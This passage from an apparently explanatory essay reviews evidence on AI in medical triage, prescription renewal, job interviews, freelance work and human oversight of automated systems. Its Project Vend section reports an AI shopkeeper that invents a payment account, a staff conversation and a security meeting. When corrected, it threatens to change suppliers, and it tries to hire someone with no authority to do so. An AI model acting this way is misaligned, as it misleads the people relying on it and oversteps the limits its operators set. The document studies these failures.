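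However, those 64 responses covered only two patients, one with worsening asthma and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient in 28 of 32 responses and the diabetic patient in 5 of 32. In four separate textbook emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction, it under-triaged the patient in none of 128 responses. Including these would lower the overall rate from 52 to 17 percent, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies are counted. The 52 percent figure is good evidence that the service handled this asthma case badly, but it is not an estimate of how often the service misses emergencies in general.

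The man with asthma had used his inhaler four times without relief. In one version, a blood test showed slightly raised carbon dioxide. Fast breathing normally lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level can mean that the patient is tiring and may soon be unable to breathe well enough. ChatGPT Health correctly described the result as an early warning sign but then discounted it, noting, for instance, that he could still speak in full sentences. The models that explained a rhyme scheme and then did not follow it failed in a similar way. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the service recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is developing. The asthma case fits this explanation, but the study tested too few conditions, only two, to establish it.

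An irrelevant detail could also change the response. When a 27-year-old described suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses. When the description also included normal blood tests, the banner appeared in none of 16 responses, although normal blood tests do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. Reassurance from friends or family had a milder effect. It raised the share of borderline cases with changed advice from 3.3 to 13.3 percent, but 30 of the 32 changed recommendations were within the range the doctors considered acceptable.

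The test could also have made ChatGPT Health look worse than it is. The service had to choose one of four levels, so it could not give the conditional advice that a nurse might give by telephone, such as going to hospital if the inhaler doesn't help within the hour. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect ordinary users to get worse results because they leave out symptoms. The Oxford-led study supports that, but in an open conversation the service could ask about them. No doctors or nurses took the same test, and the three doctors who set the right answers were part of the research team. OpenAI may have changed the service since, so the results describe it only as it was in early 2026.

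Studies of other AI triage tools have reported under-triage rates from 2 to 17.2 percent, according to *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*. None of them reported serious harm attributed to the tool. They used different definitions and patients, so their rates are not directly comparable with the 52 percent. They were also too small to rule out rare harm. A study of 877 assessments with no serious harm is still compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 290, by the same calculation that gives the mileage needed to judge a driverless fleet.

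### A model that checks the clinician's work

Results have been better in an arrangement where patients never talk to the model. Penda Health runs 24-hour clinics in Nairobi. Its clinicians enter their notes in an electronic record, and AI Consult, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks the notes at key points in the visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it detects, but the clinician still makes every decision.

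*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compares clinicians with and without the program AI Consult across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the program. These are relative reductions, so about five in six of the diagnostic errors remained.

The study found no statistically significant difference in how patients fared afterwards. The program may still have improved their health, but most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a study needs a very large number of patients to detect a small improvement. So far there is evidence that the program improves the quality of care, but not that it improves patients' health. Some of the apparent improvement in care may come from better notes, since the program flags gaps in the record and the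 doctors judged the visits from those records. OpenAI's staff co-wrote the study, so an independent trial of patient outcomes would be much more convincing.

Penda had already learned that how a program fits into a visit matters a great deal. It first tried reminders based on fixed decision trees, but these could not cover the variety of situations its clinicians faced. It then tried an earlier language model and found some improvement in care, but it still needed to make the program's alerts appear at the right moments without causing alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings when there are too many of them.

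The Penda clinicians did much of the work that the Oxford-led study left to members of the public. They examined the patient, decided which symptoms to record, and could judge whether the model's objection made sense. If the model flagged a missing detail, the patient was often still there to answer. This is a likely explanation for the better results, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. The model still couldn't know about a symptom that the patient never mentioned and the clinician never asked about, unless something in the notes pointed to it.

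### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether an AI can eventually make a medical decision without a doctor approving it first. A state law lets officials temporarily waive rules for companies that want to try out AI, and in January 2026 a company called Doctronic began using a chatbot to renew prescriptions.

Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how a chatbot renews a prescription. The patient confirms her identity on a website, and the system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. The chatbot then asks about her medicines and medical history. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it refers her to one of Doctronic's doctors.

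The chatbot may renew about 190 drugs for chronic conditions, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It has to refer the patient to a doctor if the case is complex or the information conflicts, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any time. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases. In the first, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each one soon afterwards, and in the third, doctors check only a random sample. But Doctronic described the second phase to Fierce Healthcare as a check of 10 percent of cases, which would leave nine out of ten renewals unreviewed.

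Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months, all from the first phase. The approximate results per 100 requests are as follows.

| What the AI did | What the doctor concluded | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Renewal was appropriate | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | More information was needed | 6 |
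| Referred the case to a doctor | Referral was appropriate | 19 |
| Referred the case to a doctor | Referral was overly cautious | 9 |

When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97 percent of the recommended renewals, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate. This measure favours the AI, because a second doctor could turn a disagreement into an approval but nobody rechecked the approvals. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

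A bigger problem is that the doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that he often finds patients' circumstances have changed when he sees them after six months. The list of drugs includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. If the chatbot fails to ask about signs of bleeding, a doctor who reads its notes may see nothing wrong and approve the renewal. The error would then count as a success because the doctor and the chatbot agreed.

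The state could measure this by having an independent clinician interview a random sample of patients without seeing the chatbot's notes, then counting the important facts the chatbot missed. It would also need to know how often ordinary renewals miss such facts, since a doctor who renews a prescription without speaking to the patient will not discover a new ulcer either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) raises this comparison when considering whether the AI should need access to patients' medical records, and looks at what information is normally available at renewal.

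After about three months, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. This is reassuring about the pilot as a whole, but it is little evidence of how safe the AI would be alone, because a doctor had approved every renewal. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The main hope is that patients who would otherwise run out of medicine will keep taking it. A fair assessment would have to count these patients as well as anyone harmed by a bad renewal.

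In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend its AI prescribing pilot. They wrote that renewals require "reassessment and clinical decision-making", including checks for side effects and new drug interactions (quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every case. It later removed two drugs from the pilot's list, including flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat.

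Doctronic originally needed 250 renewals in total to move to the second phase, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* now requires 250 in each group of medicines, as well as the office's approval. This is a clear improvement, since safe renewals of one kind of drug are weak evidence that renewals of another are safe. But even if none of the 250 were dangerous, the true rate of dangerous renewals in that group could be as high as about 1 in 83.

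Doctronic has said it can respond to the overly cautious referrals by tuning the system to approve more renewals. That would save some patients a delay, but the system could also approve more renewals that a doctor should have reviewed. A wrong renewal is far more dangerous for a blood thinner than for an allergy tablet, so a single setting for all 190 drugs would make little sense.

Utah has since gone further by allowing AI to write first-time prescriptions, though for drugs that carry less risk. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a company called Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments in October 2026. A doctor reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, those for the next 400 afterwards, and then at least 10 percent of prescriptions each month. The AI has to assess the skin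 and choose a treatment, which leaves more room for error than renewing a doctor's prescription. But it can prescribe only eight treatments, all applied to the skin, and their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so most mistakes should be easy to notice and reverse.

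## Job interviews and a shop run by language models

People who ask a chatbot about an illness have to decide which symptoms to mention. In a job interview, the interviewer asks most of the questions, often from a list, so a language model in that role has less to figure out for itself. Running a shop is much less structured, because the shopkeeper has to decide what to sell, how much to charge and which customers to believe. Researchers have tried language models at both jobs, with very different results.

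### The interview experiment

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits staff for other firms. The company received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, 67,056 of these were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The main results compare the first two groups, which together had 53,660 applications.

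The voice agent, Anna AI, told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It converted their speech into text, used a language model to write a reply, and read the reply aloud. Anna followed the same guide as the human recruiters, which covered the applicant's eligibility and suitability, then career goals, experience and education, and finally details of the job, with time for questions. Both Anna and the recruiters could ask follow-up questions.

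Applicants then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer. The experiment therefore tested whether AI could collect the information for a decision and provides no evidence about letting AI make the decision.

In the AI group, 9.73 percent of applicants received an offer, compared with 8.70 percent in the human group. That is 12 percent more, or about ten extra offers for every 1,000 applicants. People in the AI group were also 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to stay for at least a month. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. The AI group had these better outcomes even though 5 percent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7 percent of interviews had technical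 problems.

Leniency is unlikely to explain the extra offers. If the recruiters had simply become more lenient, the extra offers should have gone to weaker applicants, and a smaller share of offers should have led to jobs that lasted a month. That share rose slightly, because month-long stays increased by more than offers did. A revised version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) also reports that the people hired were no less productive. However, a month is a short time to judge a hire, and nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

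Applicants did not seem to mind the AI much. They accepted offers about as often after AI interviews as after human ones, and were about equally willing to recommend the firm to a friend. They found the AI interviews less natural, but fewer reported gender discrimination (3.3 percent, compared with 6.0 percent after human interviews).

When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78 percent picked the AI. Convenience may have been part of the reason, since eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that the AI let people book interviews sooner. Applicants who chose the AI had lower test scores on average, so an employer that let everyone choose and then compared the two groups would underestimate the AI.

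### Why the AI interviews may have worked better

Jabarian and Henkel think the AI gathered relevant information more consistently. In all, 131 recruiters assessed applicants, and people who repeat an interview many times sometimes skip a topic or let the conversation drift. In the revised paper, they call the AI's advantage "controlled variance", meaning that its interviews were more steadily structured but still responded to each applicant. Statistical scores have a similar advantage over judges, whose rulings vary across similar cases.

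The transcripts partly support this explanation. The AI covered more topics on average, and 42 percent of its interviews met the researchers' standard for a comprehensive interview, compared with 39 percent of the human ones. AI interviews also had more of the features that predicted an offer in human-led interviews, such as back-and-forth conversation. But a gap of three percentage points is small, and because the researchers did not vary these features at random, the transcripts cannot establish what caused the extra offers.

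Recruiters in the AI group assessed interviews they had not conducted, whereas those in the human group assessed only their own. Recruiters scored the AI interviews higher, mainly because they gave more medium scores and fewer low ones. They relied less on the interview score and more on the language test, and eWeek reports that they spent about twice as long on each review. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recruiters assessing interviews more carefully when they hadn't been busy asking the questions. The firm could check this by having one recruiter conduct the interview and another assess it.

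Even if the AI did gather better information, the result may not extend far beyond call-centre jobs. A spoken interview directly shows how an applicant would talk to customers, but much less about how someone would manage a factory. For senior jobs, the best question is often a follow-up to an unexpected answer, so a fixed guide is less useful. The trial also involved only one recruiting firm, so it could not show what would happen if many employers used the same AI interviewer.

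Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended. The firm had no role in the analysis, and the trial was registered in advance, but a repeat at a firm with no ties to the researchers would still be valuable.

### A shop in the office

In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic ran the experiment, described in *Project Vend*, with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model was told to make a profit and avoid going bankrupt.

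The model could search the web for products, set prices, keep notes, and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging system. It could also email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler. The model chose what to stock and could go beyond snacks and drinks.

The model found suppliers for unusual requests, including a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and refused orders for harmful items. But the shop lost money. After an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, others wanted metal cubes too. The model quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost, then bought many and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the shop's steepest loss.

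The model also gave discounts to people who asked for them, and other customers used those discounts to bargain down their own prices. It offered Anthropic staff 25 percent off, although they made up nearly all its customers. When an employee pointed this out, the model agreed and said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also passed up a large profit when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. The model replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

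The model may have gone back to offering discounts after agreeing to end them because it lost track of that decision. The shop's full history was too long for it to process at once, so it relied on its own notes, and Anthropic lists memory among its main problems. It may instead have failed to understand why the discounts were a bad idea, like models that can define a concept but not use it. The memory explanation is simpler, but the experiment doesn't show which is correct.

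The model also made errors unrelated to prices. For a time it told customers to send money to a payment account that did not exist. It also reported a conversation with an invented Andon Labs employee, and when a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another company to restock the shop. The next morning, 1 April, it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It eventually explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, citing a meeting with Anthropic's security team that had never happened. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

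### What better tools fixed

A follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. The shop now had software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. The model could take payment before ordering a special item, but a human still had to approve its purchases. Anthropic also told it to check prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer.

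Weeks with a negative profit margin mostly disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic considers the required checks among its most effective changes. But the company changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, so the evidence cannot show how much each change contributed. Employees had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which would have helped the shop no matter who ran it.

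Adding a manager worked less well. Anthropic set up a second AI agent as chief executive, partly to stop the first from giving things away.

| What the shopkeeper gave customers | After the AI manager arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Fell by about 80 percent |
| Free items | Halved |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. Anthropic attributes this to the manager and the shopkeeper sharing the same model, and so the same weaknesses. Another agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was more successful, perhaps because its job did not overlap with the shopkeeper's.

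The models still had trouble with people trying to trick them. An employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole part of the organisation had voted for a particular name for the AI manager. The model running the shop accepted this, confused choosing a name with choosing a manager, and announced that an employee called Mihir was now in charge. When someone reported shoplifting, the model tried to hire whoever reported it as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. Employees had to step in both times.

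One of the best-known mistakes is weaker evidence of poor judgement. An engineer proposed a contract that fixed the price of a large quantity of onions for January, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Most human shopkeepers would not have known about that law either. But a shopkeeper could reject the agents' version of the deal without knowing any law, because it was a bet on the price of onions. The agents planned to fix the price of 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound and pay the customer the difference if the market price rose. If it doubled, the shop would owe $260 and gain nothing.

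Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made them act like friends who want to be nice. This would explain the discounts and refunds, but not why the first model invented a payment account.

### Whole projects for paying clients

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that covers a broader range of work than the interviews and the shop. It uses freelance projects that someone had already completed for pay, such as animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the AI gets the client's brief and files for each of 240 projects, which took people a median of 11.5 hours and had a median price of $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

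When the index came out in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 240 projects, that is a rise from six successes to about 38.

Part of the increase came from extra help the testers gave the newer systems. They raised the spending limit from $30 a project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second AI agent to criticise the work until that agent approved it or the money ran out.

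The standard is also demanding. The researchers selected projects with good finished work, so the professional's work counts as a success in every one. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes fall short of that standard, so the AI's failure rate of 84 percent should not be compared with a human failure rate of zero.

More recently, the research organisation Epoch AI has tested models on its own regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 percent of the available marks on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested those two later models and four others, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

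AI checking AI failed in the shop, and it was also unreliable in the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched the human evaluators on older models. On two newer models, it passed far too many projects, including 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's, when people had passed 6.25 percent. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice, and current agents are often bad at using that kind of software. An AI critic can still improve the work, as it did in the latest tests, but its approval is weak evidence that the work is good.

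### Why the shop was harder

The interviewer and the shopkeeper were different models in different businesses, so comparing them can't isolate the cause of the shop's failures. The changes within the shop are more informative. Required checks made the shopkeeper's work more like following an interview guide, and showing it the cost of each item gave it immediate feedback on its prices. The human who approved purchases had a role somewhat like that of the recruiter who decided on offers. The shop did better as its task became more like the interviewer's, as one would expect if the structure of the task matters, but the newer models may account for much of the improvement.

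Customers could also gain something directly by persuading the AI shopkeeper, which could give them a discount on the spot. Job applicants wanted to make a good impression too, but the AI interviewer could not offer them a job, and an offer also depended on a recruiter and a test. A mistake in one interview affected only that applicant, whereas after one customer got a discount, the next could use it to argue for a lower price.

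The shopkeeper's failures may be partly due to the length of its task, since more decisions leave more room for errors to build up. Results from the Remote Labor Index give some reason to doubt this, because AI systems succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken people longer. But hours of human work are a poor guide to how many decisions a model has to make, because current models can finish some long jobs in minutes. The brief also stays the same throughout a project, whereas the shopkeeper's earlier promises changed what later customers expected. The index cannot test this kind of accumulation because it leaves out work that involves dealing directly with clients. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this index and two similar tests are so self-contained that even high scores would not show that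 AI could take over a whole profession.

The shop's mistakes cost little, and many of its customers were testing it for fun. Its failure rate is therefore weak evidence about ordinary businesses, where most customers just want to buy something. But those businesses would face the same danger if they let a model give away money or make promises to people who benefit when it agrees. If an insurer let a model settle claims, for example, claimants would have far more to gain than a free tungsten cube. The insurer could cap what the model may pay without approval, and have the model check a claimant's story against records the claimant cannot alter.

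The shop also had no human baseline. Anthropic judged that the first model did worse than it would expect of a human manager, but nobody tested a person running the same shop, with the same colleagues asking for discounts. The insurer could make that comparison before it gives a model real money, by having staff pose as dishonest claimants and try the same stories on the model and on its human clerks.

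## Whether people catch the system's errors

In most of the cases described so far, a person could overrule the machine. Recruiters reviewed the AI's interviews, doctors approved the chatbot's prescription renewals, and Veterans Affairs staff checked the contracts that a script had marked as dispensable. Organisations usually point to this human review when someone objects to delegation, but it is a good defence only if the reviewer notices when the system is wrong.

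The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt that people catch a system's errors in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper mainly about industrial control rooms. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to an operator, who has to watch a system that rarely fails and take over when it does, often in a situation the designers did not foresee. This is the hardest part of the job, but people can't concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens, and an operator who no longer runs the plant by hand gets out of practice. Bainbridge also noticed that companies often install a machine because it decides better than the operator, and then ask the operator to judge whether it is deciding well.

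### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. It can lead to errors of omission, as when a nurse overlooks a sick patient because no alert sounded, and errors of commission, as when she gives needless antibiotics because an alert did sound.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured errors of commission using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. In the first of three experiments, 359 people each tried seven puzzles, and about two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot. For each puzzle, the chatbot gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

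People opened the chatbot on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent of the time if it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised their average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, although about half of its answers were wrong.

The 79.8 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. People with no chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. People with a chatbot got 31.5 percent right when it gave wrong answers and 71.0 percent right when it gave correct ones. The drop of about 14 points when the chatbot was wrong is a better measure of the harm, though it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot.

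Suppose an AI system gives wrong advice in 5 percent of 1,000 cases, and staff respond to its advice as these participants did.

| | Cases | Staff follow the advice | Staff override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 950 | 881 | 69 |
| Wrong advice | 50 | 40 | 10 |

About 40 of the 50 errors pass review. If each case has only one right answer, the staff also create 69 new errors by overriding right advice. The total is at least 109, more than twice the 50 errors there would be with no review at all. Let w be the share of advice that is wrong, k the share of wrong advice that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right advice that she wrongly overrides. Review reduces the number of errors only if

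w × k > (1 − w) × f

If a system is wrong in 5 percent of cases and a reviewer corrects 20 percent of its errors, she reduces the total number of errors only if she wrongly changes fewer than about 1 percent of its correct answers. As the system improves, it becomes harder for her to reduce the number of errors. She may still be worth having if the errors she catches are much worse than the ones she adds.

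Trained staff would not behave exactly like people solving trick puzzles. A reviewer who gets wrong advice in one case in twenty, rather than one in two, would probably override correct advice less often. But if Bainbridge is right about attention, the reviewer would also catch a smaller share of the wrong advice.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A reviewer can pass a case she isn't sure about to a colleague, but only if she realises she isn't sure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. Some could also get advice from an AI. The researchers chose questions that this AI almost always got wrong.

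In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6 percent. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5 percent of answers right on average, compared with 9.2 percent for people with it. The advice must therefore have replaced some right answers as well as some admissions of ignorance. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it.

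Three of the experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the first of these experiments, payment made people consult the AI slightly less and raised their share of right answers from 10 to 17 percent. But they still declined only 2 percent of the questions and got about 81 percent wrong. Over six questions, the average participant with AI would lose about 38 cents under this payment rule, compared with 8 cents for someone without AI. In the next experiment, which reminded people of the payment before each question, those with AI declined 8 percent of the questions and those without it declined 41 percent. Results were similar when the AI's advice appeared automatically.

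The researchers' choice of questions prevents the experiments from showing how much harm AI advice does in ordinary use. Someone whose AI is usually right will often do better by answering than by declining. Several newer models frequently answered most of the six questions correctly, and nobody has tested whether usually good advice reduces declining as much as the advice in these experiments did. The experiments show that advice can make people both much more confident and less accurate, and a reviewer who feels that confident has little reason to ask a colleague.

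### Doctors without their software

The best-known medical test of Bainbridge's point about practice comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced software for spotting growths in late 2021. The clinics then used the software on some days and not others, and the researchers looked only at examinations done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

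The study had no comparison group of clinics that went without the software over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The later patients were about three years younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, who are more likely to have them. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower. But they could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

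According to The Hospitalist, the researchers were surprised that the drop was larger in clinics that had started with higher detection rates. They saw this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable. But chance may also contribute to the pattern, because a clinic with an unusually high rate in one period tends to have a lower one in the next.

Even if the software did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over an average of nearly 28 years. According to Scientific American, the researchers' explanation is that continuous use of such tools can make doctors less motivated and focused. A lapse of attention might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancerous, hardly changed, but these were too rare for the study to detect a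 small drop.

The closest study to a replication found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
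|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from 24 percent lower odds of finding a polyp to 12 percent higher. That is evidence against a drop as large as the Polish estimate, but a smaller drop remains possible. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, which an inattentive doctor may be especially likely to miss. The AI had not helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it.

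This study had no separate comparison group either. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in colorectal cancer, describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent. Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning when each clinic starts using the software, then comparing unassisted examinations in clinics that have it with those in clinics still waiting for it.

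Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If working with AI makes doctors worse at finding adenomas without it, any trial in which the same doctors work both with and without it will overstate the benefit.

### Staff who overrode a faulty score

People sometimes catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. Software gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20 based on county records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies what happened when a fault fed some of these records into the software incorrectly, so that workers saw the wrong score in some cases. The county discovered the fault only later.

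Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. This held even for the highest-risk cases, where the rules called for an investigation and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against one. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, so they could check the score against other information. However, most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. The study defined a wrong score as one that differed from what the software should have produced, so it does not show that the overrides kept children safer.

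Advisers at Georgia State University also used information that an algorithm lacked. Software flagged students at risk of dropping out, and the advisers met students and chose from 20 kinds of help, such as correcting a timetable or sending someone to a careers service. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) compared students whose records looked alike to an algorithm and found that five kinds of help were still linked to later results. Those five made up about two-thirds of everything the advisers did. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances that the records left out.

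The link is only suggestive, because it could also appear if advisers had chosen students at random and the help itself worked. In addition, the advisers were deciding how to respond to a warning, not whether it was correct. Students in the programme graduated at a higher rate than those with ordinary advising, but none of the other ten institutions in the trial found a significant benefit. If the advisers made the difference, a university that buys only the software should not expect the same result.

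In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether a score sways expert decisions. They built two equally accurate models to score 19,545 applications to a selective American university. For more than 70 percent of applicants, the two models gave scores in different bands. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. This protected applicants from arbitrary differences between the models, but it does not show that the officers could tell accurate scores from inaccurate ones, because they may have given all the scores very little weight.

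The hotline workers and advisers could learn about a case without the software, whereas many people who opened the chatbot probably had no better source of information. This probably explains much of the difference in results, but people with independent information can still be wrong to override a system. Judges who overrode a risk score also knew things it left out, and most of them did worse than the score would have. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

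### Good advice that people waste

Experts can also give a system too little weight. The economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's medical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the predictions did not, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

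Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading and treated it as an independent opinion, although both came from the same image. If a harmless shadow looks like a tumour to both the doctor and the software, their agreement is weak evidence of a tumour, but a doctor who counts it as two separate findings will become much more certain. The researchers concluded that unless doctors can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

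Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) found a similar problem in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. For instance, if a doctor is right 80 percent of the time and the AI 90 percent, the pair might be right 86 percent of the time. The AI would have helped the doctor, but the hospital would get more diagnoses right by using the AI alone.

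People and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task can more easily tell when the AI is wrong. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few tested anything like current language models. But if the pattern holds, better AI will increase the number of tasks in which a human reviewer lowers accuracy.

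### When the law requires a person

Many laws nevertheless rely on human review. European data protection law restricts important decisions made by automated processing alone. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system, and Washington State allows some uses of facial recognition only with meaningful human review. Green (2022) surveyed 41 such laws, proposals, guidelines and manuals in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*.

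Green argues that these rules fail in two ways. First, most of the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do the checking the rules require. Second, the rules reassure the public about systems that might otherwise have faced much harder questions. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm, give a clerk the final decision, and blame her when something goes wrong, while the company that sold the algorithm and the officials who bought it escape responsibility.

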